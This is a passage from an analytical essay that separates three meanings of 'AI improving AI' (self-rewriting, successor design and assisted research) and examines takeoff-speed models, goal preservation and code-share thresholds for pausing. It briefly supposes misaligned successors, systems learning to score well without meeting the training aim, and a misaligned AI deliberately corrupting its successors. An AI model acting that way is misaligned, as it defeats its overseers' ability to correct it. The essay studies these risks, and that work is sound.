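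If this explanation is right, writers should have treated the two processes as one when they imagined readable code, and separated them otherwise. Yudkowsky's essays from December 2008 fit this well. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, writing a better memory algorithm looks like any other programming job, like writing a chess program. But the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memories, so it can switch once it has a better one. Designing the algorithm and rewriting itself are then the same work, apart from the final switch, which Yudkowsky treated as easy.

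One reader made the same assumption openly in the comments, suggesting that an AI that designs the next AI using itself as a template would be a more intuitive way to describe the process. The reader thought an AI was more likely to modify its code in place, but didn't think this was relevant to the argument, since each iteration would be "in many ways" a new entity.

In the same week, Yudkowsky considered minds that are not readable programs while debating the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to improve through an economy of systems that trade improvements. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could change its own source code far more easily than it could sell that change to an AI written in different code. He added that uploads, which are software copies of human brains, would have even more trouble using such improvements. He described the brain as an undocumented mass of "spaghetti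 code" never meant for upgrades.

When Yudkowsky imagined an upload, a mind that nobody had written, he saw that inventing an improvement and installing it were separate problems. He didn't apply the point to the AI at the centre of his argument, because he assumed it would understand its own code. A trained neural network is more like the upload in this respect.

Good's text fits the explanation too, since he expected a machine built around a neural network and wrote about it designing other machines. Omohundro's text doesn't fit, because he applied his argument about self-modification to AI of every design, including neural networks, so he can't have been relying on readable code. Bostrom is a doubtful case. By 2014, trained networks were already the leading method for recognizing images, and his ambiguous sentence may reflect inherited vocabulary more than any particular view of the technology.

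The explanation also accounts for only one of the two ways the meanings were run together. Readable code makes self-rewriting hard to distinguish from successor design, but it doesn't hide the difference between a program that improves itself and one that helps its programmers. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 against people who ignored that difference.

### Writers who kept the cases apart

These people told Yudkowsky that RSI was nothing new because humanity was already improving itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he answered that inventing agriculture and using the food to support more inventors is different from an AI rewriting its own code. He allowed that the two might turn out to behave alike, but said people had to accept that they were distinct before they could argue about that.

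He made the difference precise by dividing the causes of any solved problem into five levels.

1. The *metacognitive* level is whatever builds the mind. For people it is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers or, "after some point, the AI itself".
2. The *cognitive* level consists of the algorithms that the mind runs on, such as those of the visual cortex.
3. *Metaknowledge* is knowledge about how to find things out, such as the scientific method.
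4. *Knowledge* includes facts such as how gravity works.
5. The *object* level is the problem at hand, such as building a bridge.

Human progress has changed the three lower levels but left the cognitive level roughly constant. An AI that rewrites its own memory algorithm changes the cognitive level by solving an object-level problem, so work at the top level and work at the bottom level become the same activity.

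Yudkowsky could also have used these levels to separate self-rewriting from successor design, though he didn't do so in the essay. An AI that designs a successor solves an object-level problem too, but the solution is the cognitive level of a different mind. The designer's own cognitive level stays the same, and the two levels merge only when the line of machines is considered as a whole.

Critics in the comments thought Yudkowsky had drawn the line in the wrong place. One pointed out that computers already help design the next computers and do more of the work in each generation. Hanson replied that almost anything new can look unprecedented or familiar, depending on which features a description emphasizes, so the question was which features were most relevant. Yudkowsky answered that a description too coarse to include the new feedback loop is a poor basis for predicting what the loop will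 do.

By 2013, Yudkowsky had turned this disagreement into two of his scenarios. In the one he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI progress depends mostly on what the whole world economy contributes to AI research, and no single AI's self-improvement matters much. In the other, a single AI gets sustained returns from improving itself and quickly pulls ahead. He thus treated shared research and one system's changes to itself as rival routes to progress, though his summary of Good on the first page of the same paper blurred the line between an AI rewriting itself and building another AI.

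The writer of a LessWrong post also questioned the narrow meaning, calling an AI that rewrites its own source code "just one special case". The writer thought this case unlikely, because programmers already wrote self-modifying programs without giving them a text file of their source code, and poorly defined, because many programming languages blur the line between code and data. For example, a program might change itself by adding new rules to a database, and an AI that stored its goals and some of its algorithms as data might improve without changing any code. The post's examples were older languages such as LISP and Prolog, but the description also fits neural networks, whose weights are data.

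The post also described a case that none of the usual definitions covers. In programming, a function is recursive if it calls itself, but two functions can also form a loop by calling each other. Similarly, one AI might improve a second to use it for some task, while the second improves the first for its own reasons. Neither could or would modify itself, and neither builds anything new, yet both keep getting better. Anyone who watched only for programs that edit themselves would miss this.

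### Yampolskiy's direct and indirect improvement

Yampolskiy went furthest in distinguishing the cases. If RSI means source-code improvement, as Yampolskiy suggested, the system is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, rather than to improve itself. Self-rewriting therefore becomes successor design if it goes far enough, and the shared goals link the old system to the new one.

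He then divided RSI by who makes the changes. In *direct* RSI the system makes all the changes itself, while in *indirect* RSI it shares the work with other AI systems or with a human scientist. The pair of AIs that improve each other would count as indirect.

Yampolskiy used the term hybrid for an AI program combined with a scientist. He would have been surprised if such a team had no advantage in designing AI, because people and computers had already worked well together in chess and theorem proving. A limited version already existed, since computer scientists were building better AI with software tools that kept improving. But he added that "we can't really talk about self-improvement" here, because the scientists themselves were not enhanced.

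This is the clearest early separation of assisted research from the other two processes, though Yampolskiy did not apply it consistently. He classified the hybrid as a type of RSI while denying that the existing version was self-improvement. Vinge would also have disputed his reason, since he counted a person with a good workstation as more capable than the person alone. Direct RSI is also a very strict category. If the system must make every modification, the AI that Yudkowsky described in 2002 would not qualify for most of its development.

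Yampolskiy was also strict about hardware. A system that buys more memory of the kind it already has gets faster but no better at improving itself, so he didn't count this as RSI. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory. By this rule, Good's machine that improves itself by acquiring new equipment is recursive only if it also invents the equipment. The supercomputer made from bedrock is harder to classify, because the AI invented the means of building it but may have used them only to get more computing power.

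Even so, his own introduction conflates the older texts by presenting Good, Minsky and von Neumann as echoing Turing's plan to educate a child machine. In that plan people do the teaching, and the other three each described a different process.

### The case for a broad term

In 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord chose to use RSI "very inclusively". His definition covers cases ranging from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. It includes an AI that improves its own files, an AI that builds an entirely new system, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out.

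Ord could do this because he was studying the feedback, which has the same mathematical form in all these cases. Let *I* be the capability of the current AI and *f*(*I*) the amount that one trip around the loop adds to it. Then

next *I* = *I* + *f*(*I*)

The equation works whether the next *I* belongs to the same system after an edit or to a new system after a training run. It can also include people's contribution. Suppose that in every round people add 10 points of capability and AI adds 1 percent of its current capability, so *f*(*I*) = 10 + 0.01*I*. When *I* is 100, a round adds 11 points, and 1 of them comes from AI. When *I* is 5,000, a round adds 60 points, and 50 of them come from AI. These numbers are invented, and real contributions don't add up so neatly. But the same rule applies in every round, and a term for only the later rounds would divide the process at an arbitrary point.

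Ord was stricter about what has to improve. Some recent models track how efficiently AI uses computing power, because intelligence is hard to measure. As AI becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more AI workers, and their number can grow explosively. Ord pointed out that these models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence.

The broad term is less useful outside the mathematics. Ord suggested that the dangers of RSI might justify restrictions, including "retaining meaningful human control" and bans on certain approaches. Anyone drafting such a rule would have to specify how much people must still do and which approaches are off limits, and the inclusive definition does not make those distinctions.

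Cunningham records a compromise offered by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *maximalist* RSI, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. In *prosaic* RSI, AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. These terms separate successor design from assisted research, but they include no separate category for the self-rewriting that Yudkowsky described in 2008.

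### Was the narrow meaning the original one?

Lermen objects that the broad use of RSI departs from the term's original meaning, which he takes from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, and that this change hides a difference in the consequences.

If "original" refers to the phrase, the historical claim is mostly correct. Ord traces the phrase to Yudkowsky in 2001, and the 2008 essay defends a narrow use of it against people who wanted to use it more broadly. The main qualification is that Yudkowsky's earlier account gave human programmers a large part in the process for a long time, so a project could involve people and still fall within the subject.

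If "original" refers to the idea of AI improving AI, Good's text contradicts Lermen's claim. Good published his argument 36 years before the date Ord gives for the phrase. He described a machine that designs better machines, and he expected it to contain a neural network that learns. An AI that trains a more capable network without understanding the details of either network fits that description. Good's argument didn't require an AI to edit its own memory algorithm as it runs, so in this sense the self-rewriting that Lermen calls true RSI is the later addition.

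But Good doesn't support the broadest use either. His intelligence explosion begins only when a machine can far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. He gave the machine the advantage "in speed and accuracy for routine calculation" and man the advantage "in imagination" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). A partnership on those terms is assisted research, and the machine in it is far from ultraintelligent.

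Lermen's alternative category, AI-automated research, also merges two processes. It includes both systems that build their own successors and systems that curate data and tune settings much as human researchers do. It differs from true RSI mainly in whether the AI understands its own workings. Zhang and Li's model rewrote itself by editing its own weights, but without the understanding that Lermen requires. An AI with a readable design could have that understanding and use it to build a separate successor without changing itself. Lermen's claim about consequences therefore depends more on how well an AI understands what it is changing than on whether it is changing itself.

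## What each meaning implies for speed and for keeping goals fixed

Lermen thinks that an AI's understanding of what it is changing affects both how fast it improves and whether its goals survive. Speed depends heavily on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the improvement loop takes. According to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an AI can design a better scaffold in seconds, but designing a better way to train the next model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades.

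The three meanings of "AI improving AI" lead to different forecasts because a loop may take only as long as an edit and a test under one meaning, but include a training run or a whole research project under another. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without people will exist by the end of 2028. This estimate covers when successor design could begin, but not how long each generation would take.

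Yudkowsky's *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement causes, doesn't include time either. *Why AI may not foom* makes this objection using the nuclear reaction that inspired the idea. In Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor, *k* was 1.0006 and neutron activity doubled every two minutes. A doubling at that *k* takes about 1,155 generations, so each one lasted about a tenth of a second. If an AI had the same *k* but needed a three-month training run for each generation, a doubling would take almost 290 years.

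This weakens one of Yudkowsky's conclusions from 2008. According to a summary in LessWrong's rerun of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that can improve other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (take off suddenly) when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to progress at a roughly human pace. That is plausible if generations are short, because even a *k* slightly above 1 soon produces enormous growth, but if generations are long, growth could stay at a human pace for decades.

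*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats whether an improvement's effects grow separately from how long each development cycle takes. Its reproduction number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. If cycles are long, the effects can start to grow well before anyone notices faster progress.

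### Doublings that get shorter

In 1985, Solomonoff calculated what would happen if AI sped up its own improvement. At the time, the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. Solomonoff tied the pace of progress to the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, so the doubling time would fall to two years once the machines matched the human community.

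He wrote *c* for the size of the community, which starts at 1, and *x* for the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

*R* is the rate of spending on machines, and Solomonoff chose *A* so that *x* doubles every four years if *c* stays at 1. Money buys artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more of them. *c* reaches infinity in a finite time at any positive rate of spending. This takes about 11 years if a year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price. Spending ten times as much shortens it to under five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it only to about 21 years.

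Nearly all the growth comes at the end. In the 11-year case, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold, about one more year to grow tenfold again, and then six weeks to reach infinity. Solomonoff noted that infinities like this usually mean the equations no longer hold. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and predicted at least a hundredfold increase instead.

Ord tells the simpler version that Chalmers also used, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before:

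2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Now suppose each doubling takes at least three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The table shows the computers' speed as a multiple of their starting speed.

| Time since the start | Doublings keep getting shorter | No doubling takes less than 3 months | Every doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 2 |
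| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 years | – | 512 | 4 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 | 8 |

With the three-month minimum, the first five doublings take four years, a 32-fold gain. Growth is still very fast after that, at 16-fold a year.

Yudkowsky made the same calculation in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, with a first doubling of 18 months and a second of nine. He also asked what would happen if chips stopped improving until the researchers had done ten years of work on the problem. If they were already running 64 times as fast as people, they would finish in about eight weeks. But he assumed that their robots and sensors had sped up along with their thinking, and he said the scenario wasn't realistic. If the delay came from building a factory at ordinary speed, faster thinking would do little to shorten it.

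### How fast the loop has to shrink

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec asked how far these assumptions could be weakened before the infinity disappeared. He supposed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies that speed, but thought this too optimistic because new discoveries often make older ones obsolete. To his surprise, the infinity remains even if total computing power grows only as the square of knowledge. If it grows in proportion to knowledge, the infinity disappears and growth is exponential.

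The same boundary appears in generation times. Suppose that each generation adds the same amount of knowledge and that the first takes two years. If generation *n* works *n* times as fast as the first, successive generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Each is shorter than the last, but their total grows without limit. Ten generations take about 6 years, a hundred take about 10 years, and a thousand take about 15 years. If generation *n* works *n*² times as fast, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years.

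Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked more closely at the boundary between growth that reaches infinity in a finite time and growth that doesn't. If a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *x*^1.1, it reaches infinity after 10 units of time. At the rate *x*^1.01, it takes 100 units. At the rate *x*(1 + log *x*), it grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

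Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, quotes Hal Finney's mailing-list objection to Moravec's earlier equations. Finney argued that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of the effort. Moravec had allowed for some of this by weakening his assumptions, but his equations can't show whether real research stays above the boundary.

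They also treat improvement as continuous, whereas developers have to finish training a model before it can help build the next one. Ord therefore counts separate trips around the loop. Let *T*ₙ be the time that trip *n* takes and Δ*A*ₙ the capability it adds. Ord proved that capability grows without limit by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + ... add up to a finite number (Σ*T*ₙ converges).
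- The gains Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + ... add up to infinity (ΣΔ*A*ₙ diverges to +∞).

The proof has three cases. If the trip times add up to infinity, the system can complete only finitely many trips by any given date, and finitely many finite gains make a finite total. If the gains from all the trips add up to a finite total, capability has a limit. If the times have a finite total but the gains grow without limit, the system completes infinitely many trips by a finite date, and its capability passes every level by then.

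Larger gains can't make up for a loop whose trips get shorter too slowly. Ord shows this with two imaginary loops. To put numbers on them, suppose the first trip around each loop takes a year and capability, *A*, starts at 1.

Whether a capability curve reaches infinity is a poor guide to how much capability will change within a human lifetime. In one loop, trip *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability, *A*, by 2^*A*. *A* never reaches infinity, because the total time grows without limit, but after just over two years it has 620 digits. In another loop, trip *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. *A* reaches infinity after about 100 years, but is still only about 70 after 50 years.

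If each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, the times can't add up to a finite number, so capability can't reach infinity by a finite date, however large the gains become. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. If each trip then multiplies capability by the same factor, growth eventually becomes a fast exponential until it reaches some other limit. If each trip adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. The shortest loops may also run out of improvements soonest. Ord doubts that an agent could get very far by redesigning its own scaffold every few seconds if its model stayed the same. Because these times affect growth so much, he suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report them.

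A constant speed-up could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed the same, each year would bring a decade of progress. Safety research and public debate might not speed up as much. Solomonoff had a similar worry about a scientific community a hundred times as large as the human one. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and large computers arriving within one year.

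Complete automation doesn't guarantee continued acceleration either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. AI could replace every human researcher and still not meet this definition if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI's abilities. In a research note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors listed shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the things that might end an acceleration early. They didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

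### Reading the code or retraining the model

Early writers expected self-rewriting to be fast partly because they thought an AI could edit itself directly. Yampolskiy lists the advantages people thought an AI would have over human programmers. It could inspect its own low-level workings and quickly change its source code, which people can't do with their DNA. An AI that understands its memory routine can notice a fault and fix it without waiting for a training run.

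Yampolskiy still left open whether the whole process would take seconds or years. He pointed out that a human baby has suitable hardware but needs decades of education to perform like an adult. Similarly, a system that has just expanded its memory from ten facts to forty might need months of research to find out whether it has become a better researcher.

A system that can't read its own workings has to find out by trial what each change does. Suppose an edit takes a minute and a test takes an hour. A system that knows which edit will work needs about an hour per improvement, while one that has to try 20 edits to find a good one needs about 20 hours, unless it has enough computing power to run the tests in parallel. Lermen thinks a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in capability, is very likely if an AI can see how it works and edit itself. If AI systems do research without that insight,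 he expects slower feedback but still a substantial speed-up.

Better tools for interpretability, the study of what a trained network's weights compute, could restore the missing ability. Some readers of Lermen's essay replied that an AI with good tools could examine and adjust millions of small circuits in its own network, which is the kind of simple, repetitive work AI does well. Another reader doubted that this would help much, because progress had come from more computing power, human research and experiments, while direct edits to models had contributed little. Zhang and Li's modest gains from editing weights are consistent with that doubt, but they come from an early attempt.

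If direct edits became effective, AI systems could make some improvements without waiting months for a training run to produce a new model. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, estimated how much difference that wait makes. He assumed that AI had taken over all AI research and that software progress would accelerate if models never needed retraining.

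His median estimate was that the efficiency of AI software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining would raise this to six, because developers would use one doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time. Progress would still accelerate, but the acceleration would take about 20 percent longer. If one doubling were enough without retraining, two would be needed with it, and the acceleration would take twice as long.

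Davidson's spreadsheet models gave longer delays because they assumed that training runs had not become shorter by the time AI took over the research. In one version, software had to double three times before the pace of progress doubled. Without retraining, the model reached infinity in 5 months. With retraining, it took 16 months if the first training run lasted 100 days and 10 months if it lasted 30. Davidson concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still took about three months when it began. He allowed for exceptions if companies could get large gains without retraining from scratch.

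His model with retraining updates the AI continuously, so it has no minimum generation time. If developers had to train separate models and each run had a minimum length, Ord's theorem would rule out the infinity. The 16 months is therefore better read as a rough estimate of the time to reach some very high capability. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also consider the computing power that experiments need. They found possible ways around both this constraint and the long training runs, so neither obstacle is certain to prevent runaway feedback.

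### Whether the goals survive

*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* argues that a system that modifies itself avoids the danger of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. In what it calls "hard" recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI changes its own design but keeps exactly the same memories and goals. In "easy" RSI, AIs replace human researchers and train new models from scratch, any of which might turn out misaligned. It concludes that an AI that cares about its own survival would want to cooperate with people on alignment, because a misaligned successor could destroy both the AI and people.

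One reader asked how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. The writer answered that in hard RSI, the system loses none of its stored information. But this makes hard RSI safe by definition, because a rewrite that altered the system's goals wouldn't count as hard RSI. The argument therefore can't show that an AI rewriting itself would preserve its goals.

Lermen makes the more modest claim that an AI that understands its own workings probably knows how they encode its preferences, which may make it easier to leave those preferences intact. An AI that trains successors has the same alignment problem as human developers. It has to write training tasks for a system more capable than itself, and that system may learn to score well without doing what the tasks were meant to teach. Goals could then drift further from the original with each generation.

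Even in a readable program, keeping the code that states a goal doesn't guarantee that the system will still pursue that goal. Suppose the ten-fact system has a rule never to delete a file that anyone still needs, and it applies the rule by checking the requests it remembers. It rewrites its memory to hold forty facts, but the new routine no longer records which file each request was about. The system now deletes files it would have kept, although the text of the rule hasn't changed.

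Yampolskiy asked whether a self-improving system must keep some of its code unchanged, such as its encoded goals and the module that verifies changes. He compared such code to stretches of DNA that remain the same across related species. In the memory example, keeping the goal's code unchanged wouldn't be enough, because the fault is in a part that the goal depends on.

A system could instead try to prove that each new version will pursue the same goals. Yampolskiy notes that such a proof covers only one version of the source code, so the system would need a new proof after every rewrite. He suspects that small edits to existing code would be easier to deal with than a successor written from scratch. Either would be easier to check than a trained network, which has no readable code that specifies its goals.

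Löb's theorem limits these proofs, as it limits those of a Gödel machine. A consistent system can't prove in advance that everything a new version with the same axioms proves will be true. It might be able to prove this about a version with weaker axioms, but repeating that step would leave each generation able to prove less than the one before.

The theorem counts against the claim that self-rewriting carries no risk, but much less against Lermen's weaker claim that it may make goals easier to preserve. A system can have good evidence that a new version is reliable without a proof covering all of that version's future reasoning. The theorem also applies to a separate successor that reasons from the same axioms, so it doesn't favour either process.

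Errors can also build up over many generations, as mutations do in living things. Yampolskiy was concerned about bugs that don't harm performance, because they are very hard to detect. Enough of them could cause a system to misjudge the quality of later versions. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports Clark's calculation that an alignment method with 99.9 percent accuracy in each generation falls to about 95 percent after 50 generations (0.999^50) and about 60 percent after 500.

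The generation time determines how soon those errors matter. If each successor takes three months, 500 generations take 125 years. A system that edits itself every ten minutes makes 500 edits in three and a half days. To have a 95 percent chance of keeping its goals for a year, that system would need a harmful error rate of about one in a million edits. For the same chance, a line of four successors in a year would need each step to succeed only about 98.7 percent of the time. But one small edit is probably much less likely to disturb a system's goals than a full training run, so the comparison depends on error rates that nobody has measured.

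The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects the errors. If a check caught nine out of ten errors, accuracy after 500 generations would be about 95 percent instead of 60. Successor design has an advantage here because the designer stays unchanged and can compare the new system's behaviour with its own. A self-rewriting system can keep an old copy for comparison, but if it has damaged the part that makes the comparison, it may approve the next mistake.

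Preserving goals is useful only if they were good to begin with. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it. The better such an AI was at solving its own alignment problem, the more reliably its successors would share its bad goals. In assisted research, people have a chance to catch the problem before they use one system to build the next, but they have less time to look when new systems come faster.

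## Why partial versions did not settle whether the threshold had been crossed

People can use that chance only if they agree that a loop worth checking has begun. Several partial versions of AI improving AI existed by 2026, but people still disagreed about whether any of them counted as such a loop. One of the best documented is the coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026.

### The model that helped to create itself

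In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the company described the model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a language model with a scaffold around it. The announcement lists what Codex did for the people who were building the new version:

- Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. Codex also tracked patterns over the course of training, proposed fixes, and built applications that showed researchers how the new model behaved differently from earlier ones.
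- Engineers used it to adapt the scaffold to the new model, to find bugs in how the scaffold presented text to it, and to work out why a cache so often failed to supply stored results. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic surged.
- A researcher wanted to know how much more work the model got done in each turn. The model devised simple text-matching programs to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how users responded and how far each task had progressed. It then ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report.
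- A data scientist worked with the model on new ways to process and display the results of early testing. Codex summarized the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes.

In almost every item, someone at OpenAI had a question or a fault to deal with and gave part of the work to Codex. This is assisted research, and if that is what the company's statement means, the statement is plainly true.

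OpenAI's account of Codex's role does not describe successor design well. Codex helped run the training and judge the result, but OpenAI doesn't mention it choosing the architecture, training data or training tasks. People also made the decision to build a new model.

The work on the scaffold comes closest to self-rewriting, because the scaffold is part of the system that does the thinking, but engineers asked for the changes. A year earlier, the Darwin Gödel Machine had gone further by editing its own scaffold and keeping the versions that scored well. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the model edited its own weights.

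The word "itself" is imprecise because Codex is the name of a product that has run on several models, and OpenAI doesn't specify which model did each job. Even an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex has different weights from the released model. "Instrumental" is also imprecise, since it can mean indispensable or merely useful. OpenAI reported a "powerful acceleration" of its teams but did not estimate how much longer the model would have taken without Codex.

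A loop also requires the new model to be better at making models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, provides some evidence on this from two tests of AI self-improvement. In one, the model had to reproduce changes that people had made to a large internal codebase. In the other, it had to find the causes of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the first test and slightly worse on the second.

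On these tests, the model that helped create itself was no better at AI research than the previous one. The tests could have missed a real gain, because with 20 problems, each is worth five percentage points. The model had clearly improved at other things. It scored 77.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, up from 64.0 for the previous model.

### Verdicts on the other partial versions

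*RSI is the new AGI*, published by TechCrunch in May 2026, describes two more cases. In January, one of the lead programmers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, estimated that the tool wrote "close to 100%" of his team's code. Karpathy, who wrote microgpt, had been running Auto-Research, a project in which groups of agents try to improve the training of a model about the size of GPT-2. The improvements were minor, and Karpathy wrote in March that the work wasn't "novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

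| Case | Self-rewriting? | Successor design? | Assisted research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Yes, of its heuristics, until the gains stopped | No | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, of the scaffold | Only if a new scaffold makes a new system | No, because a fixed test replaced human judgement |
| Zhang and Li's self-editing model | Yes, of the weights, with small gains | No | No, for the same reason |
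| AlphaEvolve | No | Some parts, such as chip designs | Yes |
| Claude on the weak-supervisor problem | No | No | Yes, though people chose only the problem and the scoring |
| Claude Code writing its own code | Of the scaffold, as people direct | No | Yes |
| Karpathy's Auto-Research | No | In miniature, since the small model never takes over the work | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Slightly, when it adapted the scaffold | No | Yes |

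No row has a plain yes under successor design, the process Good wrote about. The clearest cases of self-rewriting came from experiments with narrow tests, and most of the systems companies use day to day fall under assisted research. The table can support either a yes or a no to whether "AI is improving AI", depending on which column the reader uses.

### A rise without a step

Minsky described a threshold that people would cross once, after which "the world will not be the same". But between February 2025 and May 2026, Claude's share of the new code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits to more than 80 percent, and nobody could point to a day when Claude took over the work of building Claude from the company's engineers. Anthropic does identify two moments when output per engineer began to climb faster, first when Claude began to run code itself and then when it began to work alone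 for longer. People at the company were still doing recognizably similar jobs right after each change.

The length of the tasks that Claude could finish rose in the same way. Anthropic puts it at four minutes of human work in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. That is between seven and eight doublings, and there is no obvious reason to raise the alarm at the sixth rather than the fifth.

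If AI's share of the work at a laboratory rises by four percentage points every month, someone who has decided to worry at 50 percent will raise the alarm a year before someone who has decided to worry at 98 percent. During that year they can agree about every fact, and no month will differ much from the one before it.

When progress is gradual, the baseline people compare it with also tends to shift. In February 2026, many of OpenAI's researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from what they had been two months before. By summer, the job as it was in February had become normal. Almost any step looks small when compared with the previous model, so it matters whether a threshold is defined against a particular year.

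Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said of recursive self-improvement (RSI) that "it's a continuum", and that the industry hadn't yet reached the point people usually mean by the term. Cotra wrote that she "wouldn't be totally shocked" to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, the milestone at which AIs could keep the research going without people, if only barely. Both remarks are reasonable, but nobody could use them to pick a date on which to act.

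### Counting code

If there is no clear point at which AI crosses the threshold for "AI improving AI", people can track something countable instead, most obviously the share of code that AI writes. But that share could reach 100% before AI crosses the threshold.

Claude Code, for example, sounds like Yudkowsky's seed AI because it writes nearly all of its own code, but its team still decided what it should do next. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the present to earlier steps in computing, when programmers went from machine language to assembly language and then to compiled languages. Each step took them further from the workings of the machine, but a human was still "running the show". Compilers have written nearly all the world's machine instructions for decades, so a threshold based on the share of instructions that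 people write by hand would have been crossed long before language models existed.

AI-risk researcher David Krueger proposed pausing when AI writes 99 percent of code, a countable limit of this kind. In May 2026 he said AI was perhaps crossing that limit.

It is hard to say for certain whether the threshold had been crossed, because the answer depends on whose code one counts. The Claude Code team may have passed 99 percent AI-written code in January. Anthropic as a whole was above 80 or 90 percent in May, depending on the counting method. Companies that had barely adopted coding agents presumably had far lower shares. A rule for deciding whether the threshold had been crossed would have to specify the organisation, the kind of code, and how to count lines that an AI writes and a person then edits.

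Once those are settled, the limit does show that people have almost stopped writing code by hand, so they depend on AI for that work and may be losing the practice they would need to check it. But it doesn't show who has the ideas or who judges the results. Suppose people at a company write 20,000 lines a month and AI writes 80,000. If AI's output grows to 1,980,000 lines and the people work exactly as before, AI's share reaches 99 percent. Most of the extra lines could be tests and routine tools.

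Crossing the threshold also doesn't imply much extra speed. If writing code takes a quarter of an engineer's week, and every line takes equally long to write, raising AI's share of the lines from 80 to 99 percent increases the largest possible speedup only from 1.25 times to about 1.33 times.

A threshold based on the share of code AI writes can also miss the change the early writers cared about most. If an AI began to choose a laboratory's experiments and judge their results, while people kept writing a fifth of the code out of habit, the AI's share would stay at 80 percent.

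There is still a good case for a limit like Krueger's. A measure can give useful warning without measuring the threshold itself, and people can count code now, whereas nobody has a reliable measure of who supplies the judgement. An early pause would also leave time to investigate. The drawback is that companies would have to stop over a number that might mean little, which makes it harder to get them to agree in advance or to believe the warning when it comes. The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects, seems to regard the choice of measure as open. Its research agenda, quoted in TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it*, includes the question of how metrics of AI research might "serve as early warning signals" for RSI.

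### Readings that stretch both ways

The GPT-5.3-Codex announcement produced two opposite reactions. A headline in The Hans India interpreted it very loosely, calling a model that had assisted with its own development "a self-improving AI". That phrase makes self-improvement sound like a property of the model, something it might keep doing after release.

Others were already writing that "Codex built itself". Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called this an overstatement, because other software companies also use AI to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. That is a fair correction to the headlines, but a weaker reason for indifference. The same tasks have a different significance when the software is the next AI model, and it would still be true that other companies do them too if every AI company handed its research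 over to AI at the same time.

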